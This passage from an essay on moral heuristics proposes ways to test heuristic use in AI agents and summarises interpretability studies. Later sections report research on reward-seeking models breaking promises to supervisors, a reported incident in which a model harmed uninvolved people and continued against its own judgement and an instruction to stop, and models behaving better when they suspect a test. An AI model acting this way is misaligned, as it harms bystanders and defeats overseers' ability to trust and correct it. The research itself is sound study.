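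Kauppinen's objections are serious problems for the claim that moral judgment is reasoning from beginning to end, but defending agency requires only a weaker claim. Suppose a woman is angry with a colleague because she thinks he cheated, and stops being angry when she learns that he didn't. Her judgment depends on a reason, even if the last step in reaching it is a feeling. Clara's case is harder because someone's cheating is a reason to be angry with him, but a box's being already ticked doesn't by itself seem to be a reason to give.

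### Fast rules that answer to reasons

Premise 3 is false if it means people must think of their reasons each time they act. A nurse may have learned in training why patients need confidentiality. Years later, when a neighbor asks about a patient, she changes the subject without thinking. But she would answer if the patient had asked her to pass on the news. Her habit is fast, but it depends on reasons she has understood and could still act on.

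The philosopher Hanno Sauer accepts that most moral judgments are automatic, but argues that earlier reasoning can shape them and later reasoning can change them. He calls such judgments educated intuitions. The philosopher Peter Railton reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks the feelings behind quick judgments belong to a learning system, which forms expectations from experience and corrects them when they prove wrong. In their commentary on Sunstein's 2005 article, the psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright argued that people may rely more on intuition as they develop morally. They added that explicit principles have the same problems as heuristics, since people can apply a principle where it doesn't fit.

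Nadurak describes how a heuristic could become automatic. A boy who is new to a class remembers his father's advice to do what the respected students do. At first he has to work out who they are and whom to follow when they disagree. After a while he copies them without thinking. Someone could also make an automatic response more deliberate, as when a mother who always rushes to help her child decides to ask first whether the child wants help.

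People also pick up rules without discussing the reasons for them. McHugh and colleagues think this is common with taboos and may be why people struggle to defend them. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults and didn't debate its reasons, though the members may have had good ones.

How someone learned a rule matters less for agency than whether she can still correct it. One man may reason his way to a rule at 20 and cling to it at 60, long after it has stopped making sense. A woman who absorbed a rule from her parents but drops it the first time she sees it hurt someone is more responsive to reasons than he is, although she never reasoned her way to the rule.

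The philosopher Matthew Liao questions whether moral intuitions are heuristics. According to Nadurak, Liao regards heuristics as a form of reasoning and intuitions as a different kind of process. If so, anyone who uses a heuristic is reasoning, and premise 1 would count against premise 2 instead of supporting it. Gigerenzer could not accept Liao's view, because he thinks people often use heuristics unconsciously and without reasoning. Nadurak instead defines a heuristic as any method that simplifies a decision, whether or not the person controls it consciously. This definition fits Gigerenzer's usage better, but it means that a person who uses a heuristic may or may not be acting for a reason.

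### Removing the reason but keeping the cue

Researchers could test whether people are responding to a reason or only to a cue by removing the reason for a rule while leaving the cue that triggers it. For example, people often have a reason to follow medical instructions from someone in a white coat, because doctors wear white coats and know about medicine. If a patient learns that the man in the coat is an actor and still takes his medical advice, she is responding to the coat rather than to that reason.

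Clara's firm could run the same kind of test by giving new employees one of three forms at random. The first has no default. The second and third make giving the default, but the second says that a committee chose the charity after comparing many, and the third says that a coin toss set the default. Suppose 40% give with the first form and 80% with the second. If 80% also give with the third, the committee's advice made no difference. If only 40% do, the default's whole effect depended on the advice. If 60% do, half of the effect depended on it.

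Haidt's interviews were an imperfect version of this test. He tried to remove the harm from a taboo act, but most of the students Royzman and colleagues studied did not believe the harm was gone. Among the 14 who believed it and thought only harmful violations were wrong, 29% disapproved of the siblings, compared with about 82% of the other 39. We would expect this difference if the judgment depends on reasons, but the study did not assign beliefs at random, and some students may have thought the act harmful because they already felt it was wrong.

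A better test would therefore assign the reasons at random and check that people believed what they read. It should also include more than one decision, because people may take time to change even a rule that they revise in response to reasons. If on her first day Clara keeps a default set by coin toss, but she reconsiders it a week later, she has slipped into a habit and then corrected it. Researchers could also remove the default and still give the reason. If Clara gives to the same charity because she knows the committee recommends it, the reason alone is enough to move her.

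### Explaining an act and excusing it

Even if someone fails this test, others may still be entitled to blame her. Milgram began his obedience experiments partly because he refused to believe concentration camp guards who said they had only followed orders. His results convinced him that the situation often matters more than the kind of person someone is. Gigerenzer agrees that situations strongly influence behavior, but writes that "a situational understanding of behavior does not justify behavior".

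Strictly, this is only a denial that the act was right. A person can have an excuse for a wrong act, as when someone steals because a gunman threatens to shoot her. Whether a heuristic excuses someone depends on whether she could have noticed what she was doing and done something else. Burger's participants heard three times that they could leave and keep their $50. Stopping was possible, since 30% of them did, but it may not have been equally easy for everyone.

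How much we can blame people also depends on what they know about such pressures. When Milgram asked psychiatrists how many participants would obey, they predicted 0.1%. If even psychiatrists did not foresee how strong the pressure would be, we can hardly blame an ordinary participant for failing to prepare for it. In the case of mass killings, critics of the emphasis on situations might say that an officer who has studied these experiments has less of an excuse if he then puts his men in a situation where refusing means breaking ranks.

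### Luck and the control of environments

The philosopher David Matheson worried in 2006 that bounded rationality makes thinking well a matter of luck. If success depends on how well people's minds fit their surroundings, and they can't control their surroundings, they can do little to improve. Gigerenzer sees the same problem in morality, where philosophers call it moral luck. People praise or blame someone for an act that depended largely on things she didn't control. For example, Clara looks generous because of where she works, while someone just like her at the other firm does not.

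Gigerenzer answers that luck is unavoidable and that people should make use of it. He rejects the assumption that people can control their minds but not their surroundings. A Dutch campaign that sent 12 million letters about organ donation had practically no effect, but he thinks changing the default could save thousands of lives a year. He also points out that people create environments for their children and students.

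This is a good answer to the worry that people can't improve. It works less well against the worry about fairness, because the people who control an environment are often not the ones who act in it. A legislator can change the default on organ donation, but a citizen can only opt in or out. If a new default leads a million people to become donors, the legislator may deserve more of the credit than most of the donors. A child has even less say in whether her friends are honest.

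If Gigerenzer is largely right, people have less control over individual acts than they think, and their explanations of those acts are less reliable. They still have some control over their behavior over longer periods. A man who knows that he drinks when his friends do can spend Friday evenings with other people. Clara can ask how her employer chose the charity and cancel her donation if she doesn't like the answer.

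## Testing heuristic use in AI agents by controlling their environment

Clara has only one first day, so researchers can't find out what she would have done that day if her form had no default. They have to compare her with other people, or test her again when she remembers her earlier choice. With an AI agent, they can repeat the first day as often as they like, with and without the default.

Most current AI agents use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that such an agent consists of this model and a "harness", the code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps its records. The model itself has no memory, so each run starts afresh unless the harness supplies a record of earlier runs.

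Researchers can put the same AI agent in the same situation thousands of times, changing only one cue between conditions. Burger's obedience study had a margin of error of about 22 percentage points because its groups were small. With 5,000 runs in each condition, the margin would be about two points, although the results would describe one agent rather than 5,000 people.

### A test of copying against weighing

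Suppose an agent at a travel company notices that a timetable change will make a customer miss a connection. It can ask a colleague to phone the customer, which costs $20 in staff time, or do nothing. The agent can see what five other agents did in similar cases. If it copies its peers, it will do what most of them did. If it weighs outcomes, it will request the call only when the customer stands to lose more than $20.

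| What the other agents did | Customer's loss | Copying predicts | Weighing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 requested a call | $400 | call | call |
| 4 of 5 requested a call | $4 | call | no call |
| 1 of 5 requested a call | $400 | no call | call |
| 1 of 5 requested a call | $4 | no call | no call |

In real company records, most agents would probably request calls when losses were large, so nearly every case would fall in the top or bottom row, where the predictions agree. Researchers can avoid this by setting the peers' behavior and the customer's loss independently.

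An agent that weighs outcomes might still follow its peers if it takes their choices as evidence of a hidden harm or benefit. The prompt should therefore state all the consequences and say that the other agents didn't know how much their customers stood to lose.

Before the first run, the researchers write down what would refute each account. They might reject copying unless reversing the majority changes the rate of calls by at least 60 percentage points and changing the loss changes it by less than 10, and reject weighing unless the loss has the effect of at least 60 points and the majority the effect of less than 10. If the agent requests a call in 95%, 70%, 60% and 10% of runs, going down the table, the majority makes an average difference of 47.5 points and the loss a difference of 37.5. Both accounts would then be wrong, at least as complete explanations.

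The researchers can also vary how many peers requested a call, from zero to five. An agent that copies the majority should change its behavior only between two and three. If each additional peer makes the agent somewhat more likely to request a call, it is probably treating peers' choices as one consideration among several.

Finally, the researchers set aside some situations to test their predictions. After using travel cases to settle the details of the heuristic, they predict what the agent will do when it finds an allergen missing from a food label. If it copies its peers about phone calls but not about allergens, they have found a habit limited to one kind of task rather than a general rule of imitation.

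### Doing nothing and saying no

An agent might also follow a cruder rule, such as always doing nothing or always answering "no". In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for both. They gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) the same 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems. In the dilemmas, the models favored inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

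The questions about helping others are the most useful for comparing rules. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. An agent that cared only about outcomes should not show this difference if the questions are otherwise alike. An agent that always did nothing would choose the altruistic option every time when it required no action and never when it did. The models came close to this in the first case but not in the second, so neither rule explains their choices.

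Cheung and her colleagues separated a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no" by rewording the questions. Someone who hates a job that helps many people can ask "Do I quit?" or "Do I stay?" A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, and its answers don't show which option it favors. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

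The researchers also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases. Nobody could run the same comparison on Clara, because there is no copy of her with a different education.

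*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used many more cases, 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the agent must say whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend will do it unless the agent intervenes, and the agent must say whether to stop him. An agent that answers "yes" and then "no" favors killing the deer both times, and one that answers "no" and then "yes" favors sparing it. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

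The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Larger models in the same family showed less of it. The rate was 49% for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the large one. But Gemini 2.0 Flash showed action bias in 23% of pairs, so it was less consistent than its low rate of omission bias suggests. The researchers had selected scenarios on which moral philosophies disagree. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% in a random sample of all their usable scenarios.

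Under this scoring, a model that merely tends to say "no" will also appear to have omission bias. Researchers could fix this by adding the question "Will you let your friend do it?", for which doing nothing requires a "yes".

### Small changes to a story

A model may give different answers to the same prompt because its output is usually partly random. If 95% of runs produce an answer that blames someone, two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Researchers have to measure this background variation before they can attribute a different answer to a cue.

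In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that the moral conflict was unchanged in all of them. Four other models then judged who was at fault.

Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the background variation, since the models' verdicts also varied between runs on 4–13% of the original posts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, but these versions also removed the forum's jargon, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the point of view.

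Some of the edits help show whether the models imitate other people's judgments. The models blamed the writer more when she added that most people thought she had overreacted. An imitation rule predicts this, but the models may also have treated that opinion as evidence about what happened. They also blamed writers more for admitting that they had reacted the same way before. This looks like a response to evidence, since the admission doesn't include anyone else's opinion. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add that those people had heard only half of the story.

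### Choices over several rounds

Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment in which a person can spend money to reduce the electric shocks that someone else receives. They gave 11 models a text version in five forms, and measured how much money each kept for itself:

| Form of the task | Average kept |
|---|---|
| One choice, brief description | £0.36 |
| One choice, detailed description | £0.55 |
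| Repeated choices | £7.28 |
| Repeated choices, more realistic setting | £7.31 |
| As above, with a description of the other person's reaction | £4.86 |

The models looked almost perfectly unselfish when they chose once, but most kept much more when they chose repeatedly. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max, never kept anything. Part of the difference may come from the wording. The researchers asked "What would you choose to do?" in the single-choice forms and how much the model would spend on that trial in the repeated ones. Asking "how much" may suggest that a moderate amount is enough.

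The forms with and without the other person's reaction make a cleaner comparison. Describing the reaction reduced the average amount kept by £2.46, though the drop was statistically significant for only four of the models individually. GPT-4o kept exactly £10 in every run without the description and an average of £3.19 with it. It might have kept £10 each time by following a fixed rule for dividing the money, but the experiment did not test for one.

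Zhang and colleagues also cite research by Elif Akata and others in which language models played repeated games, as evidence that past play can influence a model's choices. Such games allow a better test of tit-for-tat than is possible with people, who may cooperate throughout and never reveal their strategy. With a model, researchers can write the history themselves and ask only for the next move:

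| Partner's moves so far | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Retaliates only after two defections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, defect | defect | defect | cooperate |
| cooperate, defect, cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

These two histories are enough to distinguish the three strategies. There are only 32 possible sequences of a partner's moves over five rounds, so researchers could test a model on all of them, thousands of times each.

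### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

Sometimes two explanations predict the same behavior until an agent's beliefs change. During training, an automatic grader scores many of a model's answers. The model may answer honestly because its developers want it to, or because it expects the grader to reward honesty. If the grader rewards honesty, both motives lead to the same answers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these motives by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise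 to a supervisor.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, but 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that the later version's honesty depended more on what it expected the grader to reward.

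The documents had to give the grader and the leaders opposite preferences because a model may assume that they agree. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please the company's leaders, then gave it documents about a European law that required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leaders must support the law and adopted the style. If the documents had mentioned only the grader's preference, a model could likewise have followed it to please its developers.

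Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose motives they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leaders, and the method identified the right motive in each case on short programming tasks. Researchers could check the travel company test the same way, by training one agent to copy its peers and another to weigh outcomes, then seeing whether the test can tell them apart.

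Using documents to test for imitation would be harder. Højmark and colleagues avoided describing how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the description. A test of imitation would need such descriptions, but training on them could change the model's habits directly instead of its beliefs about its peers. Researchers can describe the peers' behavior in the prompt instead, though the model may then recognize the test.

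### Comparing conduct with stated judgment

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful steps against people unconnected to its task during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of events, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the person it was targeting was real and uninvolved. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

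With about four additions, the model usually answered that continuing would be harmful and outside its task. Yet it continued in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to continue, the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The evidence therefore changed the model's stated judgment without visibly affecting its conduct. Researchers who had asked only for its judgment would have wrongly predicted what it would do, as they would have with the people who faced a real choice about shocking mice.

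Six of the seven models compared often continued even though they answered that continuing would cause harm. This finding depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the person was real.

The models also often gave poor reasons. They inferred from weak evidence that the person was part of the simulation, and every justification the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported this conclusion. This resembles Haidt's description of people who look for reasons to support a judgment they have already made.

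The experiment counts against the idea that Mythos 5 acted on its own stated assessment of harm, but it doesn't show which rule the model followed instead. Each replay began when the model was about to act, so it may have been sticking to a plan it had already made. Researchers could test this by starting some replays before the model had made a plan.

### Contamination, wording and test awareness

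Language models are trained on much of the research on moral dilemmas and economic games. A model that recognizes the prisoner's dilemma may play tit-for-tat because its training data described that strategy. This risk is greatest when researchers reuse old material. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Sonnet dilemmas in the exact wording used in earlier studies with people, which makes it easier to compare models with people but harder to rule out recall. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced the risk by using posts from early 2025, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

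A model may repeat human biases even when the story is new. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that ordinary language contains traces of these biases, which models learn from patterns of words. A better test uses a case in which the familiar pattern and the rule lead to different choices. For example, researchers could describe a prisoner's dilemma in the usual terms but change the payoffs so that each player earns more by cooperating. A model whose choices stay the same is probably responding to the familiar story.

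Wording can change a model's answers even when the content is new. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for verdicts in three different ways, a model gave the same verdict all three times in 35.7% of cases. They chose cases with equal numbers of each verdict, so the figure could be different for ordinary posts.

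Researchers can fix this by using more wordings, but not by running the same wordings more times. Suppose the effect of the peers' behavior varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With ten wordings, the average effect will have a standard error of about 6 points, even if researchers run each wording a million times. With 100 wordings, the standard error will be 2 points.

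A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier models, but Järviniemi's team thought this might be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because they were trained better or because they are aware of the test.

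Randomly assigning the cues doesn't remove this problem, because a model can be equally likely to treat every condition as a test. Researchers can at least check how convincing their simulations are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding assistants sabotage safety research, and checked that the models could not reliably tell the simulated setting from real use.

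### From one model to another, and to people

A finding about one model may not hold for another. Omission bias differed greatly between two sizes of Llama 3.1, and chatbot training introduced it into a model that had not shown it before. Researchers therefore have to repeat the travel company test for each new model, and perhaps for each new harness, since the harness determines what the agent sees and remembers.

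It is even riskier to generalize from models to people. The people in Cheung's studies did not share the models' strong tendency to say "no". When the shock experiment involved repeated choices, models kept the least money if they read about the other person's reaction, whereas people had kept more as the consequences became more real. This comparison is rough because the people faced real money and real shocks, while the models only read about them. An agent that copies its peers shows at most that imitation can produce the behavior, not that people produce it that way.

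The experiments can still help researchers design better studies of people. If a test can't distinguish an agent trained to copy from one trained to weigh outcomes, it is unlikely to work on people, whose decision processes nobody knows in advance. But if two processes lead an agent to the same choice in every situation tested, researchers have to look at the computations inside the model to tell them apart.

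## Testing heuristic use by looking inside AI models

Researchers can tell whether a person is using take-the-best or a weighted sum by recording what the person looks up. That doesn't help with a language model that has all the facts in its prompt, because the model processes every word whether or not the word affects its answer. But researchers can record and change the calculations inside a model in far more detail than they can in a brain.

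In the earlier example with halving weights, City A, which had a football team, led City B, which had a university and an airport, by only 1/16. If City B had neither, City A would lead by 1/4. Weighing the cues and using take-the-best both lead to choosing City A in both cases. But in a model that weighs the cues, the internal preference for City A should be stronger in the second case, while in a model that uses take-the-best it should be the same.

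### Probing, steering and circuit tracing

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations (2,048 in some small models) and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and neurons respond to patterns in the result. The model uses the final list to choose the next word.

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to detect some feature in a model's activations, such as whether a story involves harm. If it works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a phrase was a matter of morals, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The probes were right 83% of the time, whether they used ten attention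 heads with a large influence on the model's verdicts or ten chosen at random.

In activation steering, researchers add a direction v to the activations h while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

The direction is usually the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text, such as generous and selfish answers, and α sets the strength of the steering. If steering changes the model's choices, the direction can influence them. But steering may change the activations more than ordinary use does, so this result doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction.

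Researchers use circuit tracing to find the components that produce a model's answer. They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. They can also switch a component off by replacing its output with an average value. A change in the answer is good evidence that the model uses the component, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other components may do the same job.

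### How language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good first case because people know several ways to reach the right answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5%, did most of the computation.

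Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even, or to its size. When the answer is 158, many of these neurons each raise its probability slightly, and together they make it the most likely output. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less.

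Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron uses only a small part of the information, but the model adds up the output of many neurons, in no particular order and with no rule for stopping. The whole process is therefore closer to a weighted sum than to take-the-best, and it is not a heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense.

Later research has disputed and extended the result. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that models do use an algorithm, representing each number as a point on a spiral and combining two points to find the sum, much as moving a clock's hand four hours on from 9 gives 1. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same heuristic neurons for equations, computer code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but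 not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activations may already have contained the answer, so the models could still process the formats differently in earlier steps.

Researchers could use the same method to test Gigerenzer's claim that one rule guides moral and nonmoral choices. They could take a model's activations from a choice about car insurance in which it keeps the default, copy them into a choice about organ donation, and see whether the model becomes more likely to keep the default there.

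### Moral judgments in different contexts

For moral choices, researchers can begin with what makes a model change its mind. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They changed each story in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and another made the victims members of the person's family. They measured

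shift = P(break the rule | changed story) − P(break the rule | original story)

They gave each story to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. In the original stories, 19 of the models usually followed the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it in the changed stories, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had followed the rule most firmly shifted about as much as the others.

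Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. The average shifts, in percentage points, were:

| Change to the story | People (20 dilemmas) | Open models (108 dilemmas) | Closed models (108 dilemmas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Victims are family | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

People responded most to family ties, while the models responded most to consequences. This may be partly because the survey told people to answer by intuition. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes, a much smaller model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts in response to consequences and suffering were closer to people's than GPT-4o Mini's were.

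An average shift of ten points could come from a model that weighs considerations and becomes ten points more likely to break the rule in every dilemma. It could also come from a model that follows one rule until a cue triggers another, and so reverses its choice completely in one dilemma out of ten. Some models did reverse completely, for instance on whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When a story included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the changes affected people strongly but hardly affected the models. A rule of following authority would produce this result. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the models learned in training to put instructions first, which could give them such a rule.

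The study didn't include changes that were morally irrelevant, so some of the shift may come from adding any vivid detail.

Sauter and Schirmer tested whether they could control the shifts by steering one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the average difference in activations between the changed and original stories, giving more weight to stories where the change had affected the model's choice. They then added this direction at strengths from −5 to 5 while the model considered 32 new dilemmas. Each unit of strength altered the shift by 2.2 percentage points for consequences, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for family. For consequences, their fitted line gives a shift of 8.9 points without steering and 8.9 − 5 × 2.2 = −2.1 points at a strength of −5, so spelling out the consequences no longer made the model more likely to break the rule.

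They report that steering lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics. This understates the effect on moral judgment, because on two of the ethics test's five parts the model scored about 50% at every strength. That is roughly what guessing would give, so steering could hardly lower those scores. On the part about commonsense morality, suppressing the response to suffering at full strength reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 58.6%. The direction therefore seems to carry information that the model needs for ordinary moral judgments, as well as its sensitivity to vivid descriptions.

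### Steering generosity

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the same Llama model split 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. It gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. They then used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature has a clear meaning. They picked the 2,048 features that best distinguished the two prompts.

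Some of these features were more active on tasks that call for quick associations, such as judging whether a sentence is positive, and others on tasks that need several steps, such as math problems. When the researchers set the multi-step features to the values they had under the selfish prompt, the "generous" model gave 10.3 percentage points less. Doing the same to the quick-association features reduced giving by only 1.0 point.

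This seems to contradict the idea that generosity is the intuitive response. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels don't show human-like processes. They also read every allocation from the model's next-word probabilities, so a generous choice took no longer than a selfish one, whichever features produced it.

Steering along the same direction also changed the model's behavior in other games. In a trust game, it raised the share of money the model sent from 16.4% to 43.2%, and steering the opposite way lowered the share to 2.8%. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it didn't just make the model produce larger numbers.

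Steering that makes a model give more away could strengthen a rule of dividing equally, or it could increase the weight on the other person's payoff. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), steering raised the average amount that Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, gave away from $15 to $55 out of $100. If steering had only made equal splits more common, the average could not have risen above $50. An average below $50 would fit either explanation, so researchers would have to check whether individual choices cluster at exactly half.

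### Features that look moral

Liga, Yu and Magnini tested something close to Gigerenzer's claim that moral and nonmoral behavior share the same processes. They wrote pairs of phrases, one better and one worse, and five people checked which standard each pair involved. One moral pair contrasted comforting a crying child with mocking the child, and one prudential pair contrasted inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting it. In each of 14 models, they found ten attention heads that strongly affected moral verdicts.

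These heads contributed just as much to verdicts about prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral ones. Switching them off weakened the typical model's preference for the better version by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the others. The heads were also important for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which don't involve anyone's conduct. This only partly supports Gigerenzer's claim as applied to models. The models use the same machinery to tell good from bad in moral and other cases, but that machinery is much more general than a rule such as imitating one's peers.

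The study also shows how easily researchers can mislabel a feature. Many features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about someone's conduct, and much less active when the word was missing.

Other studies start from moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) could read these concerns from the activations of 14 models and change the models' answers by steering those activations. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for the theory's division between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups, and didn't find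 it. But there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by coincidence.

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) looked more directly for weighing. The researchers trained a small model on people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, then searched for neurons that compare the total value of the characters on each side. Removing the neurons they found reduced the model's advantage over guessing by only 8.3%. The model either decides mostly in some other way or spreads the weighing over neurons that the search missed.

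### The ignored-information test

If the agent at the travel company uses a heuristic of copying its peers, it should ignore how much the customer stands to lose. Researchers may find that the agent does the same thing whether the loss is $4 or $400. But the agent may have failed to register the loss, or it may give the loss too little weight to change the choice in those cases.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers can train a probe to read the loss from the activations just before the agent chooses. They then keep the prompt the same and replace the activations that represent a $4 loss with those from a run with a $400 loss. If the agent ignores the loss, its choice and the probability of each option should stay the same. To check that the replacement works, the researchers also make it when the agent is asked how much the customer could lose.

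| Probe can read the loss | Replacement changes the stated loss | Replacement changes the choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | the agent represents the loss but ignores it when choosing |
| yes | yes | yes | the agent uses the loss |
| yes | no | no | the replacement may have failed |
| no | not tested | not tested | the agent may not have registered the loss |

Researchers should repeat the test with different numbers of peers on each side, because the loss might matter only when the peers are almost evenly divided.

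The closest existing result comes from Liga and colleagues. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favored the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92% of the time, so they represent the difference between morals and manners. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed or swapped the direction for moral words in one layer. In seven of the eight, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all. The models therefore use this information to some extent, and may use it more than these figures suggest, since other layers could hold copies of it.

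Dummel, Rummel and Voss asked whether people who seem to use take-the-best ignore the remaining cues or take them in and suppress them. Tracing could also settle this question for a model. One component might pass on information about the customer's loss and another might cancel it. The loss would then affect the choice only if researchers switched off the second component.

### Written reasoning

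Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is much easier to study than activations, but it may leave out what caused the answer. When researchers steer a model, they know one cause of its choice, so they can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Sun and Zhang asked their model to briefly justify each choice. In the sharing game, it used the word "kind" 1.1 times per response when they steered it toward altruism and 0.02 times without steering. When they steered it away from altruism, it wrote about "utility" instead. The justifications fit the choices, but steering had changed both, so the justifications are not independent evidence of why the model chose as it did.

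Steering sometimes moved a model's words and choices in opposite directions. In a trust game where the other player had already betrayed the model, steering toward forgiveness made its responses sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously, with small amounts. Someone who read only the justifications would have thought the model had become more willing to trust. Strong steering makes a model less coherent, so such mismatches may be rarer in ordinary use.

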